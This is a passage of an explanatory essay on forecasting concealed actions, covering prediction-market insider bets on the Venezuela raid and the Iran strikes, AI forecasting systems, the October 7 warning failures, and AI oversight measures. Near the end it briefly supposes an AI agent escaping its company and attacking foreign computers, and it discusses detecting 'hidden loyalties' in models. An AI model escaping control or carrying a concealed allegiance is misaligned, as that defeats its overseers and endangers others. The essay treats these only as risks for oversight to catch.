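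The US intelligence agencies had an internal prediction market, which should have combined a crowd's advantages with access to secrets. Two researchers reported in 2018 that it was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Those reports rarely gave probabilities, so readers had to estimate the probability each one implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates may reflect the readers' own opinions. The readers also made their own forecasts after reading the reports, and these were marginally more accurate than the market's. The reports may therefore have contained more useful information than the first comparison suggested.

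### Ukraine, 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine looks like a good case for comparing secret intelligence with public forecasting. American and British officials apparently had access to some of Russia's plans and, unusually, made public much of what they had learned. In early December 2021, US officials disclosed that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, perhaps early in 2022. On 22 January the British government said that Moscow was looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv. On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to attack, that the attack would come within days, and that Kyiv would be a target.

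The invasion began on 24 February, so Biden's statement had warned of a specific event six days in advance. Few warnings of any concealed action have been as good. However, earlier press reports had named 16 February as the likely date, and no invasion began that day.

France had excellent analysts and could see the same troops, but its intelligence services reached a different conclusion from the Americans and British. The head of the French armed forces said afterwards that the French services had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. They were right about the cost. As in Zlotnick's example of the bullied neighbor, the massed troops were weak evidence of an invasion. The Americans and British seem to have done better because they had evidence of what Putin intended.

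Users of public forecasting platforms could follow the buildup in commercial satellite images, but they could also read the American warnings. Their February forecasts therefore partly reflected how much they trusted the US government. Only forecasts made before the warnings could show how well people predicted from the other public evidence alone.

Secret collection helped less with what would happen next. Many US officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and it didn't.

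### How a bet can give away a secret

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 7 cents implies a probability of about 7%. Someone who knows the event is coming can make 93 cents on each contract bought at that price, and has a reason to keep buying as the price rises. Other traders can see the rise without knowing who caused it.

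Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, considers this a strength. MS NOW's *Lucrative bets on Venezuela trigger insider trading scrutiny* quotes him as saying that the market "creates this financial incentive for people to go and divulge the information."

But the insider wants to make money, and warning people reduces his profit. Each purchase can raise the price of the next one and attract imitators or investigators, so he does better by buying amounts too small to move the market. An insider such as a sergeant may also have much less to bet than a hedge fund, even if he knows far more.

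### The raid on Caracas

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. In April, US prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army special forces sergeant who had helped plan and carry out the raid, with betting on it. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he had been involved since about 8 December and opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December. He then made about 13 bets totalling $33,034, all on US action in Venezuela or Maduro's removal, and made a $409,881 profit.

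Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers argue that he couldn't have known the bets were illegal, and they plan to argue that the bets didn't disclose classified information (Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026)). A forecaster would also want to know whether the bets disclosed anything.

The bets apparently revealed very little for most of that week. The first was placed on 27 December, but the price of the main contract on Maduro's removal had been in the low single digits for weeks and climbed only shortly before 10 p.m. on 2 January, almost six and a half hours before President Trump announced the capture. These times come from a Wall Street Journal analysis that twelve senators cited in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Letter to CFTC Chair Selig Suspicious Polymarket Trade* (2026). The raid came before the announcement, so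 Maduro's guards would have had even less time to respond to the price. The contract also ran until 31 January, so even someone who recognized the bets as a leak would have learned only that something might happen by then.

One account's activity was more revealing than the price. The account, called Burdensome-Mix, was new and had bet only on US action in Venezuela, and its stakes and winnings closely match those in the indictment. Fortune (2026) reports that it had become the largest holder of "yes" contracts on Maduro's removal well before news of the raid. Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone could have seen this, but the person who drew attention to the account did so only after the capture.

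Treating every large bet on a war as evidence of a leak will raise many false alarms. The United States had been threatening Maduro for months, and a gambler who believed the threats could have made the same bets without inside information. After the raid, another trader bet more than $30,000 that China would invade Taiwan by the end of the year, apparently because the news from Venezuela had made such an attack seem more likely (Protos' *Maduro Polymarket bet raises insider trading concerns*).

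*Illustration 18: a large bet from a new account.* Suppose a market price implies a 7% chance of a raid this month, and then a new account bets $30,000 that one will happen. Suppose also that such a bet appears before 60% of raids and in 10% of months without a raid. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the probability rises to 31%. But if the bet had already helped push the price up to 7%, the watcher would be counting part of the evidence twice.

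### Bets on attacks against Iran

Israeli authorities indicted a military reservist and a civilian on 12 February 2026 for allegedly using military secrets to bet on Polymarket during the war with Iran in June 2025. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes an account called ricosuave666 that bet on questions such as whether Israel would attack Iran "on Friday". A bet on a single day is potentially much more useful to a forecaster than Van Dyke's bets on a whole month. But the indictment came eight months after the attack, which shows how long it can take to establish that a bet was a leak.

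The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, six new accounts bet in the hours before the strike that it would happen by that date, and made about $1.2 million in total. One of them placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance.

Earlier price rises had been much larger but had proved wrong. On 14 January, traders put the chance of a US strike by the end of the month at 78%, but none came. The day before the US did strike, the contract for 28 February was down to 7%. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) collected these prices in *Whether Is Not When*. A government that evacuated its citizens whenever the price passed 50% would have done so in January and might have let them return before the attack.

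Mitts and Ofir also searched two years of Polymarket trades for accounts that might have had inside information. They flagged 210,718 combinations of an account and a market, with total suspicious profits of about $143 million. The accounts won 69.9% of these bets, far more than chance would explain. But two of the signs they used, how profitable a bet was and how soon before the event it was placed, are known only afterwards, so the search can help investigators find suspects but could not have served as a warning system in its present form. It ranked the most suspicious bet by ricosuave666 only 3,662nd.

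### Do prices move before hidden events?

Fan and colleagues come closest to scoring forecasts of concealed and open events separately. They compared 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes and ceasefires, with 51 interest-rate decisions whose dates central banks had announced in advance. They dated each geopolitical event by its first public report. For every event in both groups, they checked whether Polymarket had put the chance at 50% or more.

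| Time before the first report | Geopolitical events | Rate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 43% | 98% |
| 1 day | 56% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 64% | |
| 1 minute | 78% | |

The comparison doesn't quite isolate secrecy, because an unscheduled event needn't be secret, and central banks often hint at their decisions. The differences among the geopolitical events are more informative. One day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes. Attackers usually try to hide a strike, while diplomats often announce a meeting. But the median price was also 32 cents for ceasefires, which the two sides often negotiate in public view. Secrecy therefore can't be the only reason markets fail to predict events. Some events may be hard to predict because nobody has yet decided whether they will happen.

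These percentages also leave out surprises that no market covered. In 76 of the 208 cases, the main contract opened less than a week before the event. There may be no market on whether a quiet country will have a coup next month.

Polymarket prices were much better at showing whether something would happen than when. Polymarket often lists one question with several deadlines, and Fan and colleagues combined these prices into a forecast of the date. A week before the strike on Iran, for example, traders gave a 20% chance of a strike by 28 February and a 75% chance of one by the end of the year. This implies that if a strike came by the end of the year, there was about a 27% chance it would come in the next week. Across all such questions, only about one eighth of the information in prices concerned timing. One day before an event, the date implied by prices was typically 18 days too late.

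When the best method of reading these prices caught half of the events, 26.5% of its alarms were followed by an event within a week. The rate across all cases was only 3.9%, so an alarm multiplied the odds by about nine. That is better than the coup model that flags 32 countries, but these questions were about crises that traders were already watching.

Tracking successful traders' purchases may not help forecasters find secrets. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites research that attributes most of the useful price movements to about 3% of Polymarket accounts and identifies 1,950 accounts that may have traded on non-public information. But when Fan and colleagues added recent purchases by various groups of accounts to a forecast based on current prices, the purchases didn't help predict events within the next few days. The price may already reflect what skilled traders know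 by the time anyone identifies them. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) tried to measure leaks directly in 18 markets on the Iran conflict, but only one had all the necessary data.

### Regulators would rather stop the leaks

Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that Van Dyke's case was the first in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, brought insider-trading charges over event contracts. In late October 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the charges he had challenged. She left for trial the question of whether contracts on events such as an invasion count as "swaps", which the commodities law covers (Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026)). The trial was due to begin on 7 December. Polymarket said it was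 increasing its own monitoring, according to ABC News' *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture* (2026).

A bill in Congress would ban federal politicians, political appointees and congressional staff from betting on inside information. Mitts and Ofir doubt it would have prevented the Venezuela or Iran bets, because other laws already cover soldiers and some of the traders may have been foreigners.

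The CFTC has also brought its first manipulation case in a prediction market. It found that George Santos, a former congressman, had traded a contract related to the State of the Union address and misled the public about his travel plans in order to move the price (Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading*). A government planning an attack could try to manipulate a market too, by betting against the attack or announcing a false date. That might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, far less than a military operation.

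If the prosecutions deter insiders, market prices will reveal fewer secrets. Coplan might count that as a loss, but a commander whose soldiers are about to land in Caracas would not, because the enemy can see the prices too.

### AI systems have caught up on open questions

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its best human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI forecasters were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, its continually updated test. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times.

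Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that tournaments like the Cup are closer to exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. But by November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* judged that the best specialized systems equaled or beat top humans on conventional questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind them.

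According to the same article, AI systems had done significantly worse about a year earlier on conditional questions, which are about what would happen if something else happened first. A government facing a coup often needs that kind of forecast, because it wants to know what the plotters will do if it arrests one of them. Researchers are still measuring how much the systems have improved.

The Cup's questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data center construction. Legislators debate such restrictions in public, so a careful reader can follow their progress. Winning on questions like these doesn't show that an AI system can detect a secret plot.

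AI could still help by monitoring public information. An AI system can reassess the coup risk in 160 countries every morning, which no analyst can do, and it can read local newspapers in languages the analyst doesn't know. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such a system might detect within minutes that a president has replaced three commanders, and compare the change with every similar reshuffle on record.

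A system that combines weak clues can also double-count them, for example when ten news sites repeat one rumor. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability or trust their own reasoning too much, although people make the same mistakes.

### Access to secrets still matters

Some companies, such as Mantic, give their AI more than the open internet. Mantic, a British firm that has worked for the British government, uses paywalled datasets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But a dataset that anyone can buy is unlikely to contain a coup plotter's orders. The American companies that became suspicious of Aum Shinrikyo's purchases kept that information in their own files, where an AI reading the news wouldn't have found it.

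An intelligence service could give an AI system its secret reports. In 2024, thousands of US analysts were using a CIA-built system called Osiris, but it ran on unclassified and commercially available data, according to The Star's *US intelligence agencies’ embrace of generative AI*. A system with access to intercepted messages might combine them faster than any human team, but someone would still have to intercept them.

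Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human spies more important, because as more governments can afford good technical collection, a well-placed informant will give a government an advantage over the others. Mulligan also warns that informants could use AI to invent convincing reports, backed by fake documents, and that AI surveillance will make it harder to meet real informants safely. If so, a service would receive more false reports and fewer true ones, and the likelihood ratio of a typical report would fall. An AI forecaster that read all the reports would have the same problem.

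### Testing an AI on a past it already knows

Developers like to test forecasting systems on past events because they can score thousands of answers without waiting. The Hindustan Times describes how companies give an AI only the information available on an earlier date, then see how changing its instructions would have altered its forecast. This restricts the information the system gets during the test, but not what the underlying model learned in training. A model trained on text from 2026 has accounts of the invasion of Ukraine in its training data. If it is asked to forecast the invasion from the newspapers of January 2022, it may give a high probability because its training data included the outcome, even if it writes a sensible argument based only on the old articles.

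Developers can reduce the risk that a model already knows the outcomes by testing it on events after its training ended. They also have to check that any supposedly old webpages it reads contain no later edits. The safest method is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as Metaculus does. But coups are so rare that a model may be obsolete before there are enough of them to judge it.

Rhombus Power, a US defense contractor, reportedly used AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty. The claim is unverified, because the Associated Press report carried by The Star doesn't include a copy of the forecast or say what time window it covered or what else the company predicted.

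Even a genuine forecast would be modest evidence of skill. If one forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and another gives it 40%, the event happening favors the first by a likelihood ratio of only 2 to 1. The evidence would be weaker still if the company had made 20 such forecasts and mentioned only this one.

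## What can be done with a warning that names no date?

Most good warnings of concealed actions don't include a date, and a government that waits for a date may get it only hours before the event. Whether to act sooner depends on how much harm early action would prevent and how serious its drawbacks would be.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use the *cost-loss rule* to advise people such as road crews, who must decide whether to salt a road before they know if it will freeze. The rule is to act if

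*p* > *C* / *L*

Here *p* is the probability of the event, *C* is the cost of acting, and *L* is the loss that acting would prevent if the event came. Someone who always acts bears *C* every time, while someone who never acts loses *p* × *L* on average, so acting is better on average whenever *C* is less than *p* × *L*.

*Illustration 19: an embassy.* An embassy is in a country with a 2% yearly risk of a coup attempt. Satellite phones, stored food and a contract for evacuation flights cost $50,000 a year and would prevent $5 million of losses in a coup. They are worth buying because the yearly risk is above the 1% threshold at which they break even. Evacuating the staff for a week costs $1.5 million and would prevent a further $15 million of losses if a coup happened that week, so the threshold is a 10% risk for the week. But the risk in any one week is only about 0.04%. Keeping the staff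 away all year would cost $78 million and avoid an average loss of $300,000.

The embassy can justify evacuating once the probability of a coup reaches 10%. Getting there from 0.04% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 290, compared with 2,600 for even odds. If the flight contract also halves the cost of an evacuation, the threshold falls to 5% and the ratio needed to about 140. One good use of an undated warning is therefore to make a later emergency response cheaper.

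At a 10% threshold, as many as nine out of ten evacuations may be false alarms. Ten evacuations cost $15 million, which is what the one justified evacuation saves. But that assumes everyone still leaves the tenth time. Suppose each false alarm leads a tenth of the staff who still heed warnings to ignore later ones. If the coup comes on the tenth alarm, only 39% of the staff leave, and the embassy has spent $15 million on flights to save $5.8 million. A government that expects to issue many warnings should set a higher threshold than the simple rule gives, at least for measures that need people's cooperation.

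The rule also works only if acting doesn't make the danger worse. In 2016, Turkey's plotters started ahead of schedule because they saw the government respond, and a purge can provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. A government should count that risk against acting. For catastrophes, the main difficulty is estimating the probability. The forecasters' estimates of the risk of a man-made epidemic differed by a factor of 200 or more, so the same rule could justify spending a fortune under one estimate and doing nothing under another.

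### October 7, 2023

Even a detailed warning may not lead anyone to act. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, sent thousands of attackers into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Israeli intelligence had obtained an outline of the invasion plan in 2018 and a more detailed version in May 2022, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, titled after Israel's name for the plan. The plan identified the attacker, the targets and the method, but not the date.

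Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces that Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was ready to make. The army's worst case for a surprise attack from Gaza had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, but Hamas crossed at more than 100. Only two or three junior officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, whom the army identifies only as V., emailed senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack to say that Hamas had rehearsed it. A lieutenant colonel responded to her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, first heard of the plan after the war began.

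The plan alone gave little reason to expect an attack in any particular week. Hamas came close to using it at least twice, in the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, and Israel didn't notice either time. Raad Saad, who wrote the plan, argued against using it because he expected Israel's response to destroy both Gaza and Hamas, so a spy close to him might have correctly reported that the plan's author opposed using it. But the plan was a strong reason to keep more soldiers at the border. Ynetnews reports that Southern Command might have asked for more if its senior officers had known that Hamas had been developing the plan for five or six years.

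Because the warning gave no date, even people who took the plan seriously thought they had time. Officers at one discussion suggested returning to the subject "after the holidays." The army set up teams to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but in late September the teams largely agreed with the prevailing view that its leader did not want a war. Hamas attacked in October, before the teams' next conclusions were due in November.

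### The night before

On the night of 6 October the army received at least five warning signs, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. One was that dozens of Israeli SIM cards had become active in Gaza. At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, told other services that this and additional signs could point to an offensive. The attack began about three and a half hours later. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that agents had discounted the SIM cards because a similar number had become active at the same time the year before.

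*Illustration 20: a yearly false alarm.* Suppose the SIM cards would certainly come into use before an attack, but also do so in one ordinary week a year. The likelihood ratio is then about 52. If the risk of a large attack that week was 0.04%, seeing the cards in use raises it to about 2%. An attack would still be unlikely, but the risk would justify waking the soldiers if a night's alert did less than a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent in an attack.

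The real ratio may have been much lower. Officials said they had seen similar incidents in earlier weeks and months, and there were reassuring signs that night. If the SIM cards came into use about once a month, the ratio would be only about 4 and the risk just under 0.2%. Even that risk might have justified an alert for the 671 soldiers guarding the border.

Commanders did not raise the alert. They planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day, and the Shin Bet sent a small team south. Commanders also worried that visible preparations would show Hamas how Israel was watching it. The army's investigators later concluded that it could have increased readiness without exposing its sources. The border had been unusually quiet that Friday, which reassured some officers, as it had reassured Grabo's analysts when preparations seemed to pause before an attack.

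### What the inquiries have found

A panel under retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. According to JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*, the panel's summary concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of information, and that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert." Hanauer and Connell, writing for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, put most of the blame on leaders who rejected what junior analysts told them, and say Israel had both strategic and tactical warning. In Davis's terms, the claim of tactical warning is generous, because nobody had clear warning of the timing.

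Better intelligence collection could have helped Israel predict the timing. The Shin Bet admits that it had few spies in Gaza after Hamas uncovered an Israeli operation there in 2018. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had chosen not to monitor lower-ranking Hamas commanders. Hamas first told dozens of its members about the attack, then hundreds by Friday evening and thousands overnight. A source among them could have revealed the day, though perhaps with no more notice than the Turkish major gave in 2016.

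Some of the blame is still in dispute. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* describes a court petition by Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, against his firing. He denies dismissing V.'s warnings and says he arranged a meeting to question the division's assumptions. But he didn't invite her and scheduled it for after the holidays. The court rejected his claims.

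In October 2026 the Israeli army said it was concluding its October 7 investigations. Fabian reports in *At conference 3 years on from Oct. 7, IDF chief says military* that it now intends to prepare for a surprise attack "even when deterrence and warnings fail," and to plan around what an enemy can do rather than what it seems to want. This makes sense when intentions are hard to read, but it is expensive because many neighbors could attack and most will not. The army also wants to strike threats before they develop, which could start a war with an enemy that was not going to attack.

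A separate panel under retired general Roni Numa is examining how the army handled the plan itself. It was still working in July 2026, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*, and it can investigate only the military. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu long resisted a state commission that could examine political decisions. Karmel reports in *Knesset advances bills to form Oct. 7 state commission of inquiry* that the Israeli parliament gave preliminary approval to a bill to create such a commission on 25 November 2026, by 65 votes to 50, but that the bill needs three more votes to become law. The commission would have to deliver an interim report within a year, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026), so its first findings are unlikely before late 2027.

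### Making future evidence stronger

A government with an undated warning can also try to get better evidence later. Disclosure rules can help even if the plotters ignore them, because secrecy then has fewer innocent explanations.

*Illustration 21: an unregistered data center.* Investigators find a building with 10,000 AI chips that its owner has not disclosed. If 90% of secret projects and 45% of ordinary companies do not disclose such sites, the likelihood ratio is 2. If a new law requires registration and only 3% of ordinary companies break it, while secret projects behave as before, the ratio rises to 30.

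Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusing to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself, as nuclear agreements do. This would work less well with a government that, like Iran's, also fears being bombed.

Technical methods for monitoring data centers still need years of work, so governments would have to start with whistleblower programs, staff interviews and ordinary espionage. IFP wants the US government and AI companies to build a fully verifiable data center so that the technology is ready if governments ever agree to use it.

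Protecting whistleblowers could make a warning much more likely because many people may notice a plot. In the earlier example, with three accomplices and 50 potential witnesses who each had a 1% chance of reporting the plot, the chance of a warning was 41%. If legal protection raised each witness's chance to 3%, the chance of a warning would be 79%. Rewards might raise it further. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But rewards also encourage baseless reports. If true and false reports both became twice as common, each report would be no stronger as evidence than before, though silence would be more reassuring.

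More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 asking the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. Employees therefore seem willing to speak up, though signing a letter with so many colleagues is much safer than reporting one's own chief executive.

### Five measures for AI

The table covers two state laws, the European Union's AI Act, a pair of company pledges and a diplomatic channel.

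| Measure | What it could expose | Who or what is outside its reach | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Serious incidents and risks from models that a company uses only internally | Government projects and smaller training runs | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Serious incidents at large AI companies | Government projects and smaller companies | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
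| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | Dangerous abilities or incidents that a company has not disclosed | Military and national security projects, and models kept off the EU market | Yes, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Hidden abilities and suspicious changes to unreleased models | Companies that have made no such pledge, and anything the host company withholds | Pledged in September 2026, but not legally binding |
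| US-China AI incident channel | Incidents that one government chooses to tell the other about | Anything either government wants to hide, and all other countries | Announced in September 2026, with no power to inspect |

**SB 53** applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform in about five months at 40% of their peak speed. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from using their own models internally. The law protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to manage such risks, so an engineer who noticed something strange might not be protected. It also doesn't list a hidden loyalty as a danger, so an employee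 who found one would have to argue that it could lead to a disaster the law does list, such as a major cyberattack.

The **RAISE Act** will shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. But under both laws the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident, so shortening it doesn't help while an incident like the Medicare intrusion goes unnoticed.

The **EU AI Act** has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the same 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass in about two weeks. Companies that reach it must notify the European Commission, test their models and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. It could catch a company that conceals what a model on the European market can do, but would have more difficulty with one that keeps its best model for its own use elsewhere and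 so gives a small group exclusive access to it.

Embedded evaluators come closest to addressing that problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who can see unreleased models, training data and logs might find a hidden loyalty that the Commission would miss. But the companies decide what access to give and can withdraw it. A withdrawal would be a warning sign if the evaluators were free to announce it.

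The **US-China channel** is the weakest of the five at exposing secrets. After a summit in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Neither government is likely to use it to reveal a covert project, but it might prevent a dangerous false alarm. For example, if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered the attack. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare for future inspections.

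None of the five would do much about a criminal group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Cost, secrecy and abuse of power

IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million. By the cost-loss rule, a yearly budget of that size would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about one in 12,000. Delays to useful products and research could do more harm than the spending. IFP therefore favors measures that would be cheap or useful even if the dangers turn out to be small. Incident reporting probably meets that standard, but replacing insecure chips with ones that inspectors can trust might not.

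Companies and governments also have honest reasons for secrecy. Inspectors with enough access could steal a company's model, and an army will not want a rival to know how its AI systems work. Baker and colleagues propose limiting inspections to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and designing equipment that can confirm a project follows the rules without revealing its code or data. Much of that equipment does not exist yet. Until it does, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating will also give inspectors enough access to take valuable secrets.

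The most serious objection is that a leader could use the inspection system to seize power himself. He could learn from it who has powerful AI and which employees are willing to report their superiors. He could also accuse a rival of plotting and shut down the rival's project, much as some governments have invented coup plots to justify arrests. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and IFP warns against creating regulators that are likely to be misused.

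It also matters who receives the reports. A law that requires every whistleblower to report to an agency under the president offers little protection against a self-coup. SB 53 lets employees report to California's attorney general or to a federal authority, so they could still report to the state if a president controlled the federal agencies.
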